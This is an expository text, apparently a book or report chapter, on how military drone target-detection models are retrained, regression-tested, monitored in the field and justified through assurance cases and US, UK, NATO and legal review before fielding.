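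### ANVIL and the 24-hour update

Fast retraining shortens the time that a detector is out of date. ANVIL is a British computer-vision system that helps drones find and identify targets. According to Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, soldiers led the development of its models. ANVIL and a ground control station are part of an experimental kit that can identify new targets and adapt to changing conditions within 24 hours. Three British Army units are receiving the kit to become familiar with computer vision. Defence Online (2026) describes its use in search and reconnaissance missions.

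ANVIL builds on technology from AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports that the partners retrained models in flight at a British airfield that April. The UK government reports that in another trial, on Salisbury Plain, a British-American team retrained a model at the ground station and updated it on a drone swarm in the air. Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* describes a trial with dozens of replica mines and munitions in which the team retrained models for new threats. These accounts show that rapid retraining is technically possible, but they give no error rates from before and after an update.

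Some tests can be completed within a day. For example, 3,000 stored encounters of 10 seconds each, at 30 frames per second, contain 900,000 frames. One computer that processes frames as fast as the camera records them can finish in about eight hours. Stored recordings of ambulances are still useful when the new target is a rocket launcher, because the ambulances have not changed.

Collecting evidence about the new target takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, testers need 29 independent encounters without a miss, or 46 with one miss. Driving a single captured launcher past the camera 29 times in an afternoon does not meet this requirement, because the passes are far from independent.

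In *Test Design Policies and Practices*, a set of slides on American operational testing, Beyrodt (2023) calls continuous operational testing of a system with AI "not executable". The Department of Defense later required testing to keep pace with model development and told testers to automate as much as possible. Both positions are reasonable, because computers can rerun tests on stored images every night, but soldiers cannot repeat a field trial that often.

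### Maven's first week

Frequent updates have been part of military computer vision from the start. In December 2017, Project Maven's software began helping analysts with video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% just over a week into the deployment.

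The software needed local retraining because the team had trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, considered the first five days of a deployment essential for refining the algorithm.

It is unclear whether the 60% and 80% figures are precision or recall. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80% as an "accuracy rate" without defining the term. If the figures are precision, a higher threshold for sending detections could have produced much of the gain while lowering recall. The later video may also have been easier, or may have shown places whose footage the team had just used for retraining.

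A real improvement is still the most likely explanation, since local images usually help. But the figures don't show how the software will perform at the next location, or whether it became worse at finding any class.

Maven's managers had chosen a task for which this uncertainty was acceptable. Allen (2017) writes that experts had advised the department to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Users tested early versions during development and quickly told the developers when they were going wrong. Such feedback is a good way to improve a tool for counting cars, but it is too weak a safeguard when a system's reports could lead to an attack.

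### Releasing a retrained model

The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing and new behaviour after an update, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. Testers first run regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of earlier tests on the new version. The set should cover the full range of operating conditions and the most serious misidentifications, and developers must not train on it. Testers also have to recalibrate the scores and choose a new threshold for sending detections, because a score of 0.8 from the new version may correspond to a different probability that the detection is valid.

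The test set should also include deception tests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates in which misleading inputs fool the new model but did not fool the old one.

Testers next check the detector on the new target and on objects that people might confuse with it. If the new class is a rocket launcher on a lorry, they need many ordinary lorries, because a detector can reach high recall on launchers by labelling every lorry a launcher.

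Testers then compare the old and new versions on the same images. The table shows invented results for 1,000 encounters with vehicles that both versions should find.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 860 | 40 |
| Old version misses it | 60 | 40 |

Recall rises from 90% to 92% because the new version finds 60 vehicles that the old one missed, but it also misses 40 that the old one found. Researchers call these 40 misses negative flips. Testing both versions on the same encounters is more sensitive than testing them separately, because only the 100 encounters on which they disagree affect the difference. Even so, if both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time, so the gain could be luck.

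*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all test samples, which gives 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides the number of negative flips by the number of samples the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. It found no universal signal for predicting which correct answers an update will break. If the same is true of detectors, testers cannot safely limit the comparison to the images that seem most at risk.

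Negative flips can be common even when a model improves. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, added classes to image classifiers and measured the effect on the original classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4% in one comparison, and 9.2% of the images flipped from right to wrong. In another comparison, the error rate fell to 22.3%, yet 6.1% of the images still flipped. Their training method reduced the flips in the first comparison to about 6%. These were classifiers, so the rates do not apply to a battlefield detector, but soldiers also add a class when a new target appears.

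*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the straightforward method of fine-tuning a model on old and new data together still leads to a high negative flip rate.

The losses matter most when they fall on one class. Suppose the test contains 60 self-propelled guns, of which the old version found 54. If 30 of the 40 newly missed vehicles are among those 54, and the new version finds none of the other six, recall for this class has fallen from 90% to 40%, even though overall recall has risen. Testers should set the largest acceptable loss for each class before the test. "No significant decline" is a poor criterion for a class with few examples, because even a large loss may not be statistically significant.

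A new version that passes testing can first run alongside the old one on the same video, while only the old version sends reports. People then examine the objects on which the two disagree. If the drone's computer can't run both, the team can compare them on the ground using recorded video. The new version then goes to one or two units that have time to check its reports.

The Department of Defense wants fielded systems to be able to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode when problems occur. The unit therefore needs to keep the old model with its threshold and calibration, and decide beforehand which results will trigger the change. After a rollback, the people who receive the system's reports need to know that it no longer recognises the new target. If the camera has changed, there may be no suitable earlier version, and the safer mode may be to stop automatic reports.

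### Monitoring without ground truth

In the field, nobody has a complete record of what was in front of the camera. The easiest check is to examine the reports that arrived, but this can hide a serious decline. Suppose 100 tanks appear in September, and the system reports 90 of them and sends 5 false reports. In January another 100 tanks appear in snow, and it reports 30 and sends 1 false report. The share of reports that are valid has risen from 95% to 97%, but the number of missed tanks has risen from 10 to 70.

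precision in September = 90 ÷ 95 ≈ 95%

precision in January = 30 ÷ 31 ≈ 97%

Recall had fallen from 90% to 30%, but anyone who checked only the reports would conclude that the system had improved. The number of reports fell by two thirds, though this could also have happened because the enemy had left.

The same bias can enter the next training set. Government Executive reported that during Maven's first deployment, analysts corrected the software's labelling mistakes, which helped it learn. If people correct only the objects that the software has marked, the new training data will include its false detections but none of the vehicles it missed.

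An audit should therefore cover random samples of both sent reports and suppressed images. Suppose the system sends 200 reports in a month, of which 190 are valid, and suppresses detections of 20,000 other objects, with one stored crop for each. Reviewers examine 400 of these crops and find 4 armoured vehicles, or 1%:

estimated vehicles suppressed = 0.01 × 20,000 = 200

share of detected vehicles reported = 190 ÷ (190 + 200) ≈ 49%

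With only four vehicles in the sample, the 95% interval for the number suppressed runs from about 55 to 510, so the share reported could be between 27% and 78%. Reviewers can narrow this range by taking more crops with scores just below the threshold, where vehicles are more common, and weighting the results. They still need some low-scoring crops, because if 18,000 objects have low scores and a sample of 200 contains no vehicles, up to about 270 of the 18,000 could still be vehicles.

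To estimate how many vehicles the detector never marked, people also have to search randomly chosen stretches of complete video without seeing the detector's boxes. This is slow, but a few hours each month, spread over many flights, can reveal a collapse like the one in January.

Audits also need enough cases to detect a decline promptly. The UK Ministry of Defence requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" but doesn't give a number. Suppose reviewers check 50 independent reports each week and raise an alarm if six or more are false. If true precision is 95%, they will raise a false alarm about twice a year. If precision drops to 85%, they have a 78% chance of detecting the drop in the first week.

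Drift measures are faster because they need no labels. They compare recent inputs, such as image brightness and object size, or recent confidence scores with those from the acceptance test. On-board monitors do something similar for single images, whereas drift measures look for changes over days or weeks. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the values into bands and adds up the following for each band:

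(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 50% of scores were low, 30% medium and 20% high at acceptance, and those shares are now 60%, 30% and 10%. The population stability index is about 0.09. Credit analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable, but here the share of high scores has halved. A unit should therefore set its own alarm level using data from weeks in which audits found the system working well.

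A drift alarm does not show whether errors have increased. The arrival of an enemy tank battalion changes the scores even if the detector works perfectly. Good decoys may score just like tanks, so precision can fall sharply without any drift in the scores. Audits should therefore follow every alarm and continue when there is none.

Sometimes a patrol, another drone or a satellite image later shows whether a detection was valid. Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine recommends recording how people use a system, what it outputs, what users think and, if possible, what happened as a result. Later confirmation is valuable because it does not depend on the original image, but the reports it covers are rarely a random sample. If other sources settle 60 of 200 reports and 57 prove valid, precision among those 60 is 95%. Precision among all 200 could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%, depending on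 how many of the other 140 are valid. Commanders tend to follow up the reports they consider important or convincing, so someone should also choose a few at random.

### Approving the process or each version

If a board has to approve each version, a 24-hour update may wait weeks for approval. The board can instead approve the update process in advance, including the tests, the limits, the people responsible and the kinds of change allowed. Any version that passes can then enter service without another board decision.

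Official guidance already requires some planning for retraining and updates, and none of the guidance cited here exempts a new version from testing. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of an American toolkit for responsible AI, asks whether teams have set a schedule and procedure for collecting data, retraining and updating. The Department of Defense wants test plans to state when and how often developers train models and which regression tests follow. The UK Ministry of Defence requires procedures for continued assurance of any AI system that people intend to modify.

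Speed is the main argument for advance approval. While soldiers wait for a slow approval, they use a detector known to miss the new target or install an unofficial update. Limits set in advance are also harder to relax under pressure.

There are also strong arguments against approving a process. A fixed process finds only the problems that its designers expected. Alexander, in slides on American test research, identifies the risk that the armed services will field AI systems before testers can define and carry out adequate tests. Approving a process assumes that testers can already do this. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that continuous release can cause problems for dependable systems, because developers are planning and coding the next version while tests of earlier ones are still running.

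Small risks also accumulate. If one update in ten is harmful and the tests miss a fifth of these, each update has a 2% chance of putting a harmful version into service. With weekly updates, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 65%. If each version is allowed to lose one percentage point of recall compared with the one before, recall can fall by ten points over ten updates. Every version should therefore also meet a fixed minimum recall.

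Advance approval is reasonable for narrow changes, such as adding pictures of a new tank variant to an existing class, if the camera, operating envelope and recipients of the reports stay the same and people review the reports. A new class, a new camera, a wider envelope or sending reports directly to a weapon system should need a separate decision. The approval should lapse if the unit stops auditing suppressed images and complete video, because nobody would then know whether the updates were making the detector miss more vehicles.

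## The assurance case and the decision to field

A detector may have hundreds of pages of test results, red-team reports and audit plans by the time someone has to decide whether to field it. An assurance case arranges this material into an argument for one stated conclusion, so that the decision-maker can check whether the evidence supports it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the system sends at most one false report per 100 hours". Evidence is a record that somebody can inspect, such as a flight log or a table of results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim and justifies relying on it. It usually splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a single body of evidence is enough to settle each one.

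Most weak arguments fail at an unstated assumption. "The system sent no false reports in 300 hours of test flights" supports the claim only if the flights resembled real missions, the testers would have noticed a false report, and the forces will use the software that the testers flew. A good case states these assumptions and records the doubts about each one, which engineers call defeaters, along with what the team has done about them and what remains open. If a case lists no open doubts, probably nobody looked for any, and even a case with a dozen may justify fielding the system.

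### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies this structure to machine learning. The method, from the University of York, divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own evidence. Together the patterns form a safety case, an assurance case about preventing harm.

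Scoping comes first, before anyone chooses a type of model or a metric. The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the detector has to meet. If a second sensor or a human reviewer will catch some mistakes, the detector can have an easier requirement, but the team has to allow for automation bias. The pattern includes an explicit assumption that the system-level requirements are correct, because the argument for them belongs in the case for the whole system.

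In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into numbers it can test. These must cover both performance and robustness to changes in conditions such as lighting. In an example about self-driving cars, "identify pedestrians at the crossing" becomes a position error of at most 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that some errors are worse than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30. Domain experts or a simulation then check whether a system that met the numbers would be safe.

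The third stage deals with data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness quickly becomes impractical. An example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction has 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that few teams can cover them all, but want each team to find the gaps and explain why they do not matter. The people who collect the final verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and should keep that data from the developers.

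In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers build several candidate models, test them on internal data and select one. They log their reasons because the choice is often a trade-off. For example, five models might all meet the minimum for every class, while each does best on a different class.

In the fifth stage, verification, people who did not develop the model check it against every requirement and record how they kept the test data hidden. The more critical the model, the more independent these checkers should be, up to working for a separate organisation. Mathematical proofs count as evidence if they apply to real conditions. Hawkins and colleagues note that proving one picture's result stays the same under pixel changes below 0.06 does little to show how well the network works in rain.

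In the last stage, deployment, the team installs the model on its real hardware and tests the whole system in realistic scenarios. The team also predicts which errors the model will make and shows that the rest of the system can tolerate them. The system has to monitor whether the assumptions behind the assurance case hold, such as a minimum light level. The team repeats this stage for every update.

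AMLAS is a good guide to the questions an assurance case must answer, but it leaves some of the hardest ones open. It takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, and it does not develop the argument that the test equipment represents the equipment in the field. It also concentrates on classification, and Hawkins and colleagues published this first version before trying it on their planned case studies.

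### A worked case

An assurance case might claim that "in the stated envelope, the system sends at most one false report per 100 hours". The envelope is the one from the example requirement, which specifies open farmland in daylight, clear air, a named camera and a range of 500 to 2,000 metres. That requirement allowed two false reports per four-hour mission, so this claim is 50 times stricter.

The table covers only the claim about false reports. A detector that never reports anything would satisfy that claim, so the assurance case must also show that the system reports at least 90% of encounters.

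| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope matches the intended use | Mission plans, review by the units concerned | Units may fly in rain anyway |
| The test flights represent the envelope | Flight log by place, light and distance, with no places from the training data | Other regions may have different lookalikes |
| The testers noticed every false report | Surveyed or tracked vehicles, independent labellers | Some objects remain unclear |
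| False reports were rare enough | At least 300 independent hours without one, with the complete system | Flights over the same ground are correlated |
| Reported positions are accurate | Trials with tracked vehicles at every distance | A knock may shift the camera mounting |
| The fielded system is the tested one | Signed model file, same camera, computer and threshold | Soldiers may install unofficial updates |
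| The system recognises when it leaves the envelope | Monitor tests in fog, snow and dusk | Monitors miss some unfamiliar conditions |
| The rate stays low in service | Audits, with limits that trigger new tests | The enemy may start to use decoys |

The 300 hours come from the 3/n rule and amount to 75 four-hour missions. If the system sends one false report during the test, the test must run for about 475 hours in total. Even a system that is twice as good as required, with one false report per 200 hours, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 hours without a false report.

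A tank reported more than 20 metres from its true position also counts as a false report, so hours over empty fields test only part of the claim. Suppose the drone encounters one armoured vehicle every two hours and reports 90% of them:

reports per 100 hours = 50 × 0.90 = 45

largest permitted share with a bad position = 1 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.2%

This leaves no allowance for rocks or sheds. If the position errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation in each direction must be about 7 metres or less. For a drone 300 metres up and 2 km away, with no laser range measurement, a 7-metre error corresponds to a vertical pointing error of about 0.03 degrees, so a small drone could fail this sub-claim even if its detector never made a mistake.

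If the position evidence holds up, the weakest sub-claim is that the test flights represent the envelope. The testers can strengthen most of the others by measuring more carefully, but this one depends on flying over varied places. All 300 hours over one range cover the same sheds, and if none of them resembles a tank, another 300 hours there will add almost nothing. Seventy-five missions over 75 different places would be far better evidence.

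The enemy can also use decoys to make the claim false while the system is operating within its envelope. Ten good decoys in one field could cause ten false reports in an afternoon. The claim should therefore explicitly exclude decoys, and the case should include the results of the decoy tests so that a commander can judge how the system would perform if the enemy uses decoys.

### Objections and replies

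Critics say that suppliers write assurance cases to persuade, because they want to sell the system and start from the conclusion that it is good enough. For example, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some 30 years of flying, had undermined work on the safety case. The contractor had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

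The usual remedy is independent challenge, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who failed to check it properly. Challengers need their own test data, enough time, and the right to attach their disagreement to the case. Asking them for the strongest argument against fielding the system also helps, because a request for comments tends to produce corrections of detail. Defenders of assurance cases can add that Haddon-Cave could find the failed steps because somebody had written them down.

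Confidence in a whole case is also hard to express as a number. If a team is 95% sure of each of the eight sub-claims, and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only 66% sure that all eight hold. Most of those 95% figures would be judgements anyway. A small doubt can also outweigh a large amount of testing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the system would then send one false report every hour:

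expected rate = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06 per hour

This is six false reports per 100 hours, almost all of them due to the 5% doubt. The objection is valid for overall confidence scores, which suggest unjustified precision. The arithmetic is still useful for deciding what to do next, because in this case another 1,000 hours over the same range would help much less than a few flights somewhere new.

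The most serious objection is that test evidence does not cover conditions that nobody thought of. No argument can fix this, and Maven's results outside the desert show how much performance can drop. The best response is to narrow the claim and stop automatic reports in conditions it does not cover. But a claim that covers only clear summer days is of little use to a unit that fights all year, and soldiers will be tempted to use the system in snow if they have nothing else. The case should therefore state what the unit will do when the weather changes, and the authority should ask whether the unit can realistically follow that plan.

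### American rules

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions. With some exceptions, senior officials must also review a weapon before development and again before fielding if it can select and engage targets without further human input. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected need the testing but not the senior review.

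A camera that only sends reports may fall outside the directive, even if a gun crew fires on every report. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This makes sense for detectors, because a false report can do the same damage whether the camera is part of a weapon or connected to one by radio.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, assigns the duties. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. A "trusted agent" helps to maintain the withheld test data. Each service's operational test agency plans and runs the tests, including tests of whether users notice when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. Test organisations also advise on contracts so that the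 government obtains the trained model and its training methods, which a supplier has little reason to hand over after the sale.

Programmes on a special oversight list need approval from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to depart from the manual. The manual requires testers to collect evidence and develop a rationale for performance across the full range of use, which comes close to an assurance case, but it sets no acceptable error rate. It also excludes generative AI, so it has no equivalent rules for general-purpose models like those in the Vals AI study. The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing covers the earlier tests, but it offers advice rather than requirements.

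The institutions behind these rules are changing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The aim, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December.

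Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing. The concern is reasonable, although faster approval does not have to mean weaker evidence. The memorandum also calls for standard methods for testing high-security AI systems (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which could save each programme from developing its own, but a directive cannot speed up the collection of independent encounters in winter.

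The offices responsible for unmanned systems are also new. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for such systems, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next steps towards a command that Hegseth proposed in October. The official who accepts a system's risk may therefore change between the first test and the last, which is a good reason to keep the argument in writing.

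### British rules and the CETaS study

The main policy in Britain is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence supplements with a template model card and sets of assurance questions. The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* gives more practical guidance. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's account of the handbook, says that the handbook follows the life of an AI system and shows suppliers how the ministry expects them to provide evidence.

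A model card is a short document that sets out a model's intended use, its limits and test results in relevant conditions. A data card does the same for a dataset. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a broader system card for British national security that also covers legal, supply-chain and ethical matters. Cards make gaps easy to find, because an empty field for "performance in snow" is obvious. But they list facts with no argument that the facts are sufficient. For instance, a card could give a precision of 99% but omit how common targets were in the test.

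Suppliers may also be reluctant to fill in the cards. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* acknowledges this and recommends contract clauses that require suppliers to share the information.

Even with these documents, British practice is at an early stage. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 interviews that CETaS researchers conducted with government and industry between August and October 2025. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence testing, but called AI assurance in defence "nascent", "not mature" and "in an exploratory phase". They mentioned shortages of technical staff and secure computing. One said that colleagues saw assurance as pausing to think about the problem, and valued it less than pressing ahead with delivery. Interviewees were more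 positive about the intelligence agencies, which started earlier and built their own expertise.

The study interviewed only fifteen people across defence, intelligence, policing and industry, and it recorded their opinions rather than inspecting actual assurance cases. It also set out to help a market grow, and companies that sell assurance benefit from the view that government lacks it. Still, several critical comments came from government participants, who had less reason to exaggerate. CSIS likewise wants to make the ministry an "intelligent customer" of AI.

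The study builds on an Alan Turing Institute report from September 2025, *Assuring AI-enabled uncrewed systems*, which looked for promising practice in defence. Both bear on who should do the checking. In-house teams understand the mission and keep what they learn, but take years to build. Outside assessors are available sooner, but Karner and colleagues found no certification scheme that buyers could use to identify competent ones, and no authoritative independent body with the legitimacy to inspect and approve AI for defence.

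One interviewee favoured a mixed model in which government sets the criteria and thresholds, industry builds and assures systems to meet them, and government then validates the result with its own or third-party tests. This is probably the best option for target detection, as long as government also keeps the test images. The ministry's Model Arena, where suppliers compete to show how well their models perform, could help select candidates. But Karner and colleagues note that such contests cannot easily test AI inside a complete system, where position errors and lost messages arise.

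### NATO, Europe and legal review

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and lawfulness, and set up a review board the following year to help put them into practice. The principles help allies ask similar questions, but a tester cannot pass or fail a detector on "reliability" until someone specifies a maximum error rate and the operating conditions in which it applies.

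The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force or border agency uses the same detector, the Act can apply. In 2025 the European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence, and the EU's aviation safety agency has published guidance on assurance for machine learning in civil aircraft. Military buyers can borrow from both, but neither legally requires them to produce evidence about target detection.

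Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell what evidence a reviewer saw.

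States can disagree about whether a reporting camera counts as a means of warfare. If its reports feed directly into attacks, it is safer to conduct a legal review. The law prohibits weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective. To judge whether the system complies, a lawyer needs to know how often it confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles, at what distances, and who checks its reports. The review should use the same evidence as the assurance case, and any conditions it sets should become part of the operating envelope. Any change that needs a separate fielding decision should also reopen the review. Passing the review does not make later attacks lawful, because commanders still have to judge each one.

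### Refuse, restrict, monitor or accept

The authority that makes the fielding decision has more options than yes and no, and can combine some of them.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | What the authority should add |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system exceeds a limit on grave confusions, or all the evidence comes from the supplier | A list of the evidence that would change the decision |
| Restrict | The evidence is good for some conditions or recipients | A way to enforce the restriction |
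| Field with monitoring | The claim is plausible but unproven, and people can correct errors in time | Audits, limits that trigger withdrawal, a tested fallback |
| Accept the risk | The need is urgent and the evidence falls short | A named person, written reasons and an end date |

Suppose the system in the worked case has flown only 120 independent hours and made no false reports. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 120 = 0.025 per hour, or 2.5 false reports per 100 hours. This evidence is consistent with the claim of one per 100 hours but is not enough to support it.

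Refusing to field the system is the cautious choice, but the unit will then continue with whatever it uses now. Hawkins and colleagues list comparison with an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria. If human observers in the same conditions send four false reports per 100 hours and find no more vehicles than the system does, a system with an upper bound of 2.5 false reports per 100 hours would be an improvement. The authority can only make this comparison if somebody has tested the observers too.

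The authority could instead restrict the system to farmland like that in the trials and send its reports only to analysts who receive a cropped image and have time to check it. Software can enforce these limits with a map and a list of permitted recipients. A written instruction alone is much weaker, especially when a unit is under attack.

Ten drones that each fly four hours a day under monitoring would add the missing 180 hours in less than five days. Those hours count towards the claim only if somebody establishes whether each report was valid, and the authority should treat unresolved reports as false. The drones would probably all fly over one sector, so the result would provide little evidence about the next one. The authority should also decide in advance how many false reports will end the trial.

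A commander who expects an armoured attack tomorrow may reasonably accept the risk without any of this. The record should then state that the evidence supports 2.5 false reports per 100 hours and mark the original claim of one per 100 hours as unproven. Otherwise the next unit may receive the system with a claim that nobody has established and no new evidence except combat use.
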